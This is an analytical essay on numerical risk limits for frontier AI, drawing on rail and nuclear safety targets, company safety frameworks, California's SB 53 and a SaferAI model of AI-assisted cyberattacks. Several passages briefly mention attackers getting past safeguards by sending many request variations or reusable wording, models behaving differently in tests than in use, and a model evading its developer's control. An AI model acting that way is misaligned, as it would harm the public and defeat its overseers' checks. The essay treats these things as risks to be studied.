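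A test can answer the question about capability, but judging whether the safeguards are good enough requires an estimate of risk. The Forum says that developers' risk estimates are mostly qualitative. When developers do use numbers, these often come from experts and not from historical data. The process therefore relies on an uncertain estimate twice, first to choose the trigger and then to judge the safeguards.

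The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. It asks developers who sign it to define tiers for each large-scale risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and based on a model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The definitions may also include risk estimates. Developers must explain how the tiers show that the risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. Unlike the 10⁻⁹ target, the Code doesn't set a maximum probability of harm, and each developer proposes what counts as acceptable.

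*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how far developers had put that idea into numbers. It scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published as of October 2025 against 65 criteria from established risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

| What the framework should contain | Result for the twelve companies |
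|---|---|
| A risk limit that gives both severity and probability as numbers | All scored 0% |
| A risk limit that is at least partly numerical | Nine scored 0% and three scored 10% |
| Numerical triggers, such as a score on a named test | Eight scored 10% or less, and none more than 25% |
| Risk modelling to show that the triggers and safeguards keep risk below the limit | One scored 50%, and the rest 25% or less |

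For example, a limit of less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage would meet the strictest of these criteria. No company had published a limit like this, or probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios.

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which favours numerical limits, and their criteria reflect this. They also scored only what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than that in private. But their findings matter for the middle view too, because Koessler and colleagues also want companies to define risk thresholds. Developers have adopted capability thresholds without stating the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them.

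This may partly be because the methods don't exist yet. If a company copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion, it would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes problems that come from a lack of scientific consensus from those where AI developers depart from established practice or fail to apply it. The estimates are weak largely because of the lack of scientific consensus. The missing limits are harder to excuse on those grounds, because established practice is to set the criteria for acceptable risk before analysing it, and a company can decide how much harm it would accept without knowing how much its model will cause.

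### Frameworks that change

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places.

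Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its framework. One version had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. The next version, from September 2025, refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company. They acknowledge that a company may have learned that its original commitment was badly chosen, but without a published reason, outsiders can't tell whether the company corrected a mistake or weakened its commitment.

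In February 2026, Anthropic removed a more important commitment, its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. It published extensive reasons for doing so, which critics could at least dispute.

The law may give companies a reason to be vague. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. It is easier to prove that a company exceeded a precise threshold than that it broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable". The fine therefore makes commitments more binding, but it could also discourage companies from making precise ones unless the regulator prescribes how precise they must be.

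### The risk that a threshold hides

A company that sets a capability threshold always accepts some risk, because models just below it are released without the extra safeguards. Stelling and colleagues object that companies leave this risk implicit. A company might have one trigger for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, both labelled "high". If models just below one trigger would cause one expected death a year and models just below the other would cause 100, the company is probably spending its safety budget in the wrong place, and neither its managers nor a regulator could tell from the labels.

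Some frameworks make the accepted risk even harder to see by measuring it relative to the risk from competitors' models. In this approach, which developers call marginal risk, a company considers only how much its model adds to the risk that other models already create. The argument for it is that holding back a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that a fixed standard could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others release models with weaker safeguards.

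It acknowledges, though, that the marginal approach can lead to "risk creep". Suppose each new release may add 10% to the risk already on the market. After ten releases the total is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times

what it was at the start, although every company stayed within its limit. A limit on total risk would reveal this, but someone would have to estimate the total.

### Bands instead of exact figures

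A developer who finds exact probabilities misleading can use bands, each typically covering a factor of ten. An analyst would then say that an attack has between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of succeeding, rather than a 0.3% chance. Koessler and colleagues call such scales semi-quantitative and say that a risk threshold can take this form. Analysts often plot likelihood bands against severity bands in a grid called a risk matrix, and decide in advance which cells are acceptable.

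Ziosi and colleagues cite Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) among the researchers adapting methods of risk analysis from nuclear power and aviation to AI. These methods break a scenario into parts, and the bands widen when analysts put the parts back together. Take an invented scenario whose likelihood is the product of three factors:

chance that someone attempts the attack × chance that the model gives crucial help × chance that the attack then succeeds.

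If each of the three factors has a tenfold range, from 1% to 10%, their product has a 1,000-fold range, from one in a million to one in a thousand. The extremes are unlikely, since all three factors would have to be near the same end of their ranges. If the factors are independent and uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale, 95% of the results fall within a roughly 90-fold range.

Even a band this wide can be enough for a decision. If the limit is one in 100, the whole band is below it and a better estimate wouldn't change the decision. If the limit is one in 100,000, it falls inside the band, and the company can't yet show that the model is below the limit. The company can then look for better evidence on whichever factor is easiest to measure, or add safeguards as if the limit had been exceeded.

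Bands therefore make a decision less sensitive to minor assumptions, as the rail robustness condition requires, but they don't guarantee that the decision will be robust. Estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% are practically the same but fall in different bands, much as similar rail hazards can fall in different severity classes. Reporting only the band hides how close the estimate was to the edge, so it helps to give the range as well.

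### Confidence in a safety case

Numbers can also express how confident someone is in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. A safety case's conclusion rests on narrower claims, such as that the tests brought out the model's full abilities and that the safeguards stop most misuse.

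If the conclusion depends on all of these claims, it is less certain than any one of them. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, their confidence that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

The claims in a real case are rarely independent. Suppose reviewers are 95% sure of each of ten claims. Their confidence that all ten are true could be as high as 95% if the same hidden flaw would make them all false, but it would be 50% if no two could be false together. If the claims were independent, reviewers would have to be 99.9% sure of each to be 99% sure of all ten.

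A figure of 60% means that there is a 40% chance that at least one claim is false. This is not a 40% chance of disaster, because the model may still be safe even if a claim is false. The developer can raise confidence by adding a second argument. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, the chance that both are unsound is only 16%. But if both assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, an error in that assumption could undermine both, just as a common-cause failure can disable duplicated brakes.

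Doubt about the argument matters most when the claimed risk is very small. Say that a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million per year, that there is a 1% chance that the argument is badly wrong, and that the true risk would then be one in 1,000. The overall risk is

(0.99 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.01 × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

which is 11 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. Improving the calculation from one in a million to one in a billion would hardly change the total, whereas finding and fixing the mistake could reduce it greatly. This is a good reason to treat a very low figure in a safety case as a summary of one argument, and to spend effort on attacking the argument's assumptions.

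### What safety engineers say is missing

AI developers took the idea of a safety case from industries such as nuclear power, and some specialists from those fields think AI researchers left out much of the method. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, object that frontier AI developers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a model they have already finished. The developers usually argue that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find enough to worry about.

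To show that an aircraft engine is safe, engineers test it, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but they also argue from the decisions they made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case before training, include choices such as what data to leave out, and keep it up to date until they retire the model.

Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, and they ask whether, under it, a badly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazard only when someone can foresee damage on that scale. Rail law avoids this problem because any condition that could lead to an accident counts as a hazard, and the size of the possible accident affects how strict the target is.

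The critics look to the British test of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, rather than to a numerical target. They expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly for systems as complex and uncertain as frontier models. They also point out that multiplying probability by severity doesn't work for human extinction. If the harm counts as infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk, and no developer could ever release anything.

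Feakins and colleagues suggest industry standards that work like safety integrity levels, with defined requirements for each hazard. These standards would make developers' promises easier to compare, but they would also bring the old dispute about safety integrity levels into AI. The paper mentions the long-standing reservations about those levels.

An emphasis on process fits the rail precedent better than a numerical target for AI would. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws from training, so the failures those flaws cause are systematic in the rail sense. The 10⁻⁹ calculation leaves out systematic failures.

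A careful process still leaves some risk. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that learned dangerous biological information from its training data. The developer can't remove all of that information, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests and, because that training is imperfect, adds further safeguards. In other industries, a named person or organisation then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, and the safety case records that decision. A rough estimate of the remaining risk, even in bands, would give them a basis for deciding.

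## What an AI target would measure and how low it would be

A regulator who wanted to hold AI developers to a figure like 10⁻⁹ would first have to decide what to measure. The rail target is a rate of failures per operating hour for one function of one technical system. Engineers mostly agree on what these terms mean for a train's brakes, but they are much harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model.

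### The system, the function and the failure

In rail law, a technical system is a product or an assembly of products, including its software, design and documentation. For AI, the system under assessment would have to include the safeguards and access rules as well as the model, because the danger from a model also depends on who can use it and which safeguards surround it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model could be unacceptable if anyone can download it and acceptable if only the developer's staff can use it. The system would therefore change whenever the developer changed the safeguards or access rules. If the developer published the model for download, users could also remove the safeguards.

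Rail engineers can take a system's functions from standard lists. Jovicic advises them to define each function at the lowest level at which a failure could directly kill someone. A general-purpose model has no such list, because its users think of new tasks for it every day. A regulator could pick one function that matters for safety, such as refusing to help with attacks, and set a limit for that. This would look more like a rail target, but would cover only the harms the developer had thought to guard against.

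Misuse may not involve a failure. If a criminal asks a model to find weaknesses in a program and it does, the model has worked correctly. A security engineer could have made the same request for a good reason. A regulator could count the answer as a failure of the safeguards, but the developer may have chosen to allow such requests because most are legitimate.

The harm doesn't follow "directly" either, because the criminal still has to break into a network without the owner noticing. In rail terms, the owner's defences are a barrier, but a rail barrier counts only if someone is responsible for it and monitors it. An AI developer can't make sure that every hospital updates its software.

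### Deliberate attack

The 10⁻⁹ target is for random hardware failures, so rail engineers don't use the calculation for sabotage. In the brake example, the duplicated chain meets the target because two independent parts rarely fail within the same ten hours, but a saboteur can disable both in that time.

Engineers deal with deliberate attack under separate security standards. The European specification for railway cybersecurity, TS 50701, uses four security levels borrowed from industrial control systems. Each level describes the kind of attacker the system should withstand, from someone who breaches it by accident to a skilled and well-funded group. The levels don't include failure rates. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also separates safety from security. Its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), covers only safety, and the regulator judges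 security under another set of principles.

A calculation shows why an average failure rate says little about attackers. Suppose that a model's safeguards let through one harmful request in a million. Someone who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal. Someone who uses software to send a million independent variations has a good chance of getting at least one answer:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

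An attacker who finds wording that gets past the safeguards can reuse it or share it with others, and the safeguards may fail nearly every time it is used. The developer can detect and block accounts that send thousands of suspicious requests. The risk then depends on how well this detection works against people trying to evade it, which the failure rate for ordinary users doesn't measure.

### Misalignment as a systematic fault

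In rail terms, misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, is a systematic fault, like other flaws from training. Rail engineers don't assign rates to such faults. A regulator who copied the rail rules faithfully would therefore set a failure rate for the computers running the model and require a development process for the model itself.

Acmena, an Australian rail consultancy, reaches a similar conclusion about AI inside railway signalling. It thinks failure-rate targets may still be relevant to the hardware that runs an AI program. The program itself is harder to assess, because it can behave unpredictably and fail in ways nobody foresaw. The current European standard for railway software marks AI as "Not Recommended" in systems with a safety integrity level.

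Copying the process requirements would be difficult too. Rail standards can recommend techniques for specifying and checking software because people decide what each part of the program should do. AI developers have no agreed set of techniques that reliably produces an aligned model.

### Copies, models, developers and years

A regulator could depart from rail practice and count every catastrophic failure, whatever its cause. The limit would then depend heavily on the choice of unit. Suppose that a developer runs a million copies of a model all year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the copies run for a total of

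1,000,000 × 8,760 = 8.76 × 10⁹ hours.

A limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per copy-hour would allow nearly nine catastrophes a year. The imaginary fleet of 1,000 trains, with one function failing at exactly that rate, would have a failure about once in 200 years. The copies would have more failures because they run about 1,750 times as many hours in total as the trains.

A copy-hour is also hard to define. One computer can answer many people at once, and a fast model does more in an hour than a slow one. Counting requests would avoid this problem, but at a billion requests a day, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per request would allow one catastrophe a day on average.

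The regulator could apply the limit to something larger than a copy. Imagine ten developers that each run five models, with a million copies of each model, and suppose that everyone is exactly at the limit:

| What may fail at 10⁻⁹ per hour | Catastrophic failures per year, worldwide |
|---|---|
| Each copy | 438 |
| Each model, with all its copies | 0.00044, or one in about 2,300 years |
| Each developer, with all its models | 0.000088, or one in about 11,000 years |
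| All the developers together | 0.0000088, or one in about 114,000 years |

Each choice of what the limit applies to has a weakness. A limit per copy lets the total risk grow with sales. A limit per model rewards a developer for releasing two slightly different models instead of one. A limit per developer lets the total grow as new companies enter the market. A single limit for the whole industry requires someone to divide it among competitors.

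Other industries already have to divide limits like this. Nicholls (2020) explains that published limits on accidents with many deaths cover all hazards together, so engineers must work out smaller targets for single events. Acmena gives a rail example in which a signalling system may fail to detect a train no more than 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. The system has 70 units, so each gets an equal share:

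5 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 70 ≈ 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

Dividing a limit of 10⁻⁹ per model-hour among a million copies in the same way would leave each copy with 10⁻¹⁵ per hour.

This division makes sense if the copies fail independently, but copies of one model share the same training and therefore the same faults. Their behavior still varies somewhat, because they work on different tasks and their outputs are partly random. But an event that reaches many copies at once, such as a news story or a software update, could trigger the same fault in all of them.

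Suppose that a million copies of an AI system each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If they fail independently, there will be about nine separate failures a year. If they always fail together, all million will fail at once about every 114,000 years on average. The average number of copy failures per year is 8.76 in both cases, so a limit on the rate per copy does not distinguish between them. With separate failures, investigators could at least learn from some of them before the damage became global.

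Shared faults also weaken the evidence from use. If a million copies ran for a year without a catastrophe, the zero-failure bound would put the rate below about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per copy-hour, well within the target. But the bound assumes that failures are independent and that future conditions will resemble past ones. If the copies share a fault that appears only in conditions that haven't arisen yet, a million copies provide no more evidence about it than one would.

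A calendar year is probably a more useful unit for the public than an operating hour, because people care how often catastrophes happen, however many hours the computers run. But an annual limit needs a safeguard, because a developer could otherwise run a very dangerous model for a week and average the risk over the year. ONR allows nuclear operators to run higher risks for short periods if they can justify them, but the justification shouldn't rely only on averaging the risk over a longer time.

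### Tolerable risk in other industries

The rail target of 10⁻⁹ per hour equals 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year of continuous operation, which falls between the two British nuclear limits of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ a year. But the nuclear figures limit a particular person's risk of being killed, while the rail figure limits how often one function may fail, whether or not anyone dies.

Some regulators also limit societal risk, the risk that one accident kills many people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out such a limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

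| Source | What it limits | Limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rail design target | Failure of one function in continuous use | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ONR | Death of one person from accidents | 10⁻⁴ unacceptable, 10⁻⁶ low enough to leave alone |
| ONR | 100 or more deaths from accidents at one site | 10⁻⁵ unacceptable, 10⁻⁷ low enough to leave alone |
| HSE | 50 or more deaths in one event from one major industrial activity | 2 × 10⁻⁴ intolerable |
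| Example from Stelling and colleagues | More than $500 million of damage from AI | 10⁻² |

The AI example, which is only an illustration, is more than 1,000 times looser than the rail figure.

The British limits are less strict in practice than they look. ONR's figures have no legal status, and inspectors use them to decide where to focus. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals, describes a policy of not enforcing improvements where the only concern is societal risk.

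The HSE figure also has a local origin, in a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, the plants made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI catastrophe could resemble a chemical plant accident even less than these do.

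### From a train crash to global harm

The 10⁻⁹ target applies to accidents that could kill many people. Rail law has no higher severity class, so a crash that could kill 20 people has the same target as one that could kill 500. This is reasonable for trains, because deaths are limited by how many people are on board and nearby. Jovicic compares an accident that affects a whole train to the loss of an aircraft. Nobody had to decide how much stricter the target should be for an accident that could kill a million people, so we can't derive a limit for global harm from the rail figure.

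A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish between unrelated deaths and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Suppose AI gives each of the world's eight billion people a one in a million chance of dying each year. If the deaths are unrelated, about 8,000 people die every year. But the individual risk would be the same if each year carried a one in a million chance of everyone dying at once. In both cases, it equals the level that British regulators consider broadly acceptable.

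Societal risk limits distinguish between these cases by becoming stricter as the number of deaths rises. Engineers draw them as an FN-curve, a graph of how often accidents that kill N or more people may happen. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators who limit deaths usually set several such pairs of likelihood and severity rather than one.

An FN-curve needs a starting point and a slope. Take HSE's limit of one in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths as the starting point. A simple rule is that ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. A stricter rule, which Dutch authorities have used for hazardous plants, makes them 100 times less likely. Extending both rules far beyond their intended range gives these limits:

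| Deaths in one event | Limit per year, simple rule | Limit per year, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 8 billion | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |

The two rules set the same limit for an accident at a chemical plant, but their limits for human extinction differ by a factor of 160 million. Choosing between them is a moral judgment about how much worse it is for people to die together than separately. Neither rule accounts for the future generations who would never exist. Even the looser limit for extinction is far too low for an analyst to verify.

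### Severity lines in law

AI legislation in the United States has so far focused much more on how bad a harm must be than on how likely it may be. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the harm must come from a single incident.

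SB 53's threshold specifies a severity but no probability, so it is not a risk limit. HSE's limit uses almost the same number of people but adds a frequency of one in 5,000 a year. Under SB 53, only the word "material" distinguishes a one in ten chance of killing 60 people from a one in ten million chance.

The $1 billion line in SB 53 applies to a single incident, not to total damage over a year. If criminals used AI to commit 10,000 thefts of $100,000 each, the damage would total $1 billion, but no single theft would come near the line. Conversely, a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion incident has an expected cost of only $100 million a year, although the incident would cause 100 times the damage needed to reach the line. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a benchmark for expected harm, and acknowledge that a model could exceed it without crossing the line in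 SB 53.

Legislators have changed the threshold. An earlier version of the California bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. So did the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, as reported in Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*. Anterola and colleagues put the figure in the New York law at 50. These changes affect which incidents count, but not how probable such an incident is allowed to be.

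Setting an AI target also requires choosing how to weigh injuries against deaths. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, so 51 serious injuries would exceed its threshold. The Australian rail risk model that Acmena describes counts ten serious injuries as one death, so the same incident would count as about five deaths.

SB 53 largely leaves the question of probability to the companies. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, large developers must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues point out that the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a standard shared by all developers.

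A draft federal bill from Anthropic sets a similar threshold. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would present evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release. The reported provisions set no minimum probability, so judges might have to decide case by case how likely a catastrophe must be before the government can act.

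### Who sets the limit

Behrens and Özcan found that the government agencies that set risk limits in other industries weigh the risk against the technology's benefits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would also leave the decision on AI to regulators, while researchers and civil society assess how severe the harms could be. Koessler and colleagues also favour leaving the decision to regulators, and suggest that public consultation could help them choose.

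The argument for a public decision is strongest when some people get the benefits and others bear the risk. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* says that society then has to rely on the public's overall attitude to risk instead of each person's own. In Britain, Parliament provides the framework for major industrial hazards and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces it.

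Applying this to AI is difficult because the people at risk may live anywhere. The ministers who accepted the risk on Canvey Island answered to a Parliament in which the island's residents had a representative. No legislature represents everyone an AI catastrophe could harm, so if California or the United States set a limit, it would also be accepting a risk on behalf of people who can't vote there.

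Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard for all frontier developers, which any company could exceed. They worry that without one, a careful company will come under pressure to match the weakest rules among its competitors. By contrast, the EU rail target is a ceiling on what countries can normally demand.

The case for letting companies choose is that they know their own systems best. ONR lets nuclear operators define their own measures of risk and uses its own figures as a check. But an operator needs a licence from ONR to run a reactor, whereas AI developers generally don't need one to release a model. A regulator who disagreed with an AI company's limit would therefore have much less power to act.

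Whoever sets the limit also has to decide how to count benefits. The rail target ignores them, so a very useful train is not allowed worse brakes. Anterola and colleagues also count only the harm from AI-assisted attacks. They acknowledge that this overstates the net harm, because a model that can find weaknesses in software can also help defenders repair them. They call for a separate estimate of that benefit. HSE considers who benefits when it sets limits for individuals. It tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for members of the public, on whom others impose the risk for the good of society.

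Subtracting benefits from harms works best when they are similar in kind. Suppose that a model saves 100 lives a year through better medical care and has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths from the disaster is

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 per year,

so the model saves as many lives as it costs on average. Someone who looked only at expected deaths would be indifferent to its release. Under the simpler of the two FN rules, the chance of the disaster would be 10,000 times too high.

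## Estimating the added harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

AI-assisted cyberattacks are probably the easiest of the large AI risks to estimate, because analysts can start from records of existing attacks and measure most of the damage in money. A numerical limit should therefore work for these attacks if it can work for any catastrophic AI risk.

In December 2025, SaferAI, which has made much of the case for numerical limits, published one of the first detailed attempts to estimate the added harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

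### From a test score to a dollar figure

The researchers first chose scenarios. They combined types of attacker, target and attack into hundreds of possibilities, then narrowed these to nine with the help of four security experts. The attackers range from amateurs who trick small firms into paying false invoices to government spies. The researchers preferred common attacks and dropped unrealistic ones. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine are not a representative sample of cybercrime.

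In the second step they write each scenario as a multiplication:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

An attacker has to complete every stage of an attack, such as getting into a network and spreading through it, so the chance of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage. Each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. The calculation is like an AND gate in a fault tree, with a successful attack as the top event instead of a failed brake.

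Third, they estimate each number for attackers who get no useful help from AI. They use police reports, security companies' statistics and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A security expert then reviews the figures. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and one scenario.

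The fourth step is to pick indicators of what an AI model can do. The researchers considered more than 20 sets of hacking tests and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real weaknesses that companies paid people to find. Neither covers skills such as deceiving an employee by email, so for the stages of an attack that rely on such skills, the experts had to guess from scores on quite different tasks.

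Fifth, experts estimate how each number in the multiplication would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Their estimates form a table linking test scores to risk, which anyone can consult when a new model comes out.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from the range an expert considered plausible, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of possible yearly losses, which lets the researchers make statements such as "there is a 10% chance that the damage exceeds $1 billion".

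### Human experts and simulated ones

For the fifth step, Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Working alone, each expert first answers every question with a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons in a meeting run by skilled forecasters, and afterwards each gives a final set of answers.

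Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered a single scenario, in which a gang holds a medium-sized company's data to ransom. Each expert was asked to estimate ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 sets of estimates per round.

The experts also differed in how they made their estimates. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the group has a reason to be less certain and should give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, and the correlations ranged from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for attackers without AI and gave a value one-third as large for attackers who had it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

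They also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a guess about how many new criminals AI will attract has no upper limit.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it play five specialists, including a malware analyst and someone who defends company networks. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

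Only the ransom scenario has estimates from both human experts and a language model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the method multiplies the inputs together, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the language model's. The experts also became less certain as the AI they were asked about became more capable, while the language model's uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

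Murray and colleagues also report that the simulated experts could tell hard tasks from easy ones, gave sensible answers when the researchers described a stronger attacker or defender, and gave similar answers whichever of the two test sets they saw. These results show that the estimates are fairly consistent, but all of them could still be, for example, ten times too low.

### What the nine models found

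The AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for amateurs running email scams, because AI could already write personalised messages and research their recipients. An AI model that could solve every task in both test sets would raise the risk much further. The input that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

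In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransom attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts' explanation was that current AI might mislead or slow down a skilled attacker. That could be true, but part of the fall was an artefact. The estimates without AI had long upper tails, which pulled up their averages. For the estimates with AI, the language model tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average dropped even where the best guess had barely changed.

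The human estimates also depend on their upper tails. In the ransom scenario, the average increase was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. A small share of very high results largely determined the average, and the experts had the least evidence for those results.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They assumed that attackers could get around an AI model's safeguards and that defenders would not improve, and they left out entirely new kinds of attack. They also say that experts probably can't account properly for rare, enormous losses when estimating an average. Some of these limitations make the risk look too high and others too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

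### One attack path in numbers

The ransom scenario shows how much depends on the inputs. Murray and colleagues published these values for gangs without AI:

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

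The low and high values are meant to leave out the most extreme 5% at each end. An attack has nine uncertain stages, with chances of success between 50% and 90%. Multiplying them gives

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 6.4%.

With the most likely values, the expected damage is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million per year.

If AI raised the chance of success at each of the nine stages by only a tenth, the overall chance would be multiplied by about 2.4 (1.1⁹), bringing it to about 15%. An expert who overestimated the chance at every stage by a tenth would overestimate the overall chance by the same factor.

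The $104 million is also not the average. The ranges stretch further upwards than downwards, so the average of each input is higher than its most likely value. The researchers use a distribution whose average is

(minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) ÷ 6.

If we treat the low and high values in the table as the minimum and maximum, the average number of gangs is 13.5 and the expected damage is about $180 million. This is why the method simulates the whole range instead of just multiplying the best guesses.

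Now suppose, with invented figures, that an AI model increases both the number of gangs and their chance of success by half. The damage rises by a factor of 2.25, from $104 million to $235 million, so AI adds about $130 million. If a regulator allowed $100 million of added damage from this kind of attack, the developer's safeguards would have to prevent about a quarter of the increase.

That requirement changes completely if we move two inputs, the number of gangs and their attempts, within the published ranges:

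| Gangs and attempts without AI | Damage without AI | Added by AI | Share that safeguards must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gang, 75 attempts | $3.9 million | $4.9 million | None |
| 10 gangs, 200 attempts each | $104 million | $130 million | 23% |
| 40 gangs, 500 attempts each | $1.04 billion | $1.3 billion | 92% |

The top and bottom rows are unlikely, because both inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges. Moving from ten gangs to 40 is also hardly a "minor" change under the rail robustness condition.

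But a much smaller choice also makes a big difference. The researchers got ten gangs by multiplying an estimated 200 gangs of the right size by three shares: 40% that target medium-sized firms, 40% that both steal and lock the data, and 29% that get in by the route in the scenario. For the second share, they had several published statistics, which measured slightly different things and ranged from about 30% to 96%. If they had used 83%, another of these statistics, the number of gangs would have roughly doubled, and safeguards would have to prevent about 60% of the increase instead of a quarter. Choosing between two industry statistics is a minor assumption, so this estimate fails the robustness condition.

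Estimates of the number of attempts also varied. One, based on how much work a gang can do, was 150 a year. Others, based on known successes and on how much income a gang needs, were 350 and 400. The researchers settled on 200. They rejected a widely quoted figure of 493 million ransom attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 attempts per criminal and probably counted every automated scan.

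AI multiplies the damage by 2.25 in all three rows of the table, because the uncertain number of gangs affects the damage both with and without AI. Errors in that number therefore mostly cancel when an analyst compares two AI models, but not when a regulator applies a limit in dollars.

### A $1 billion limit on a $500 billion problem

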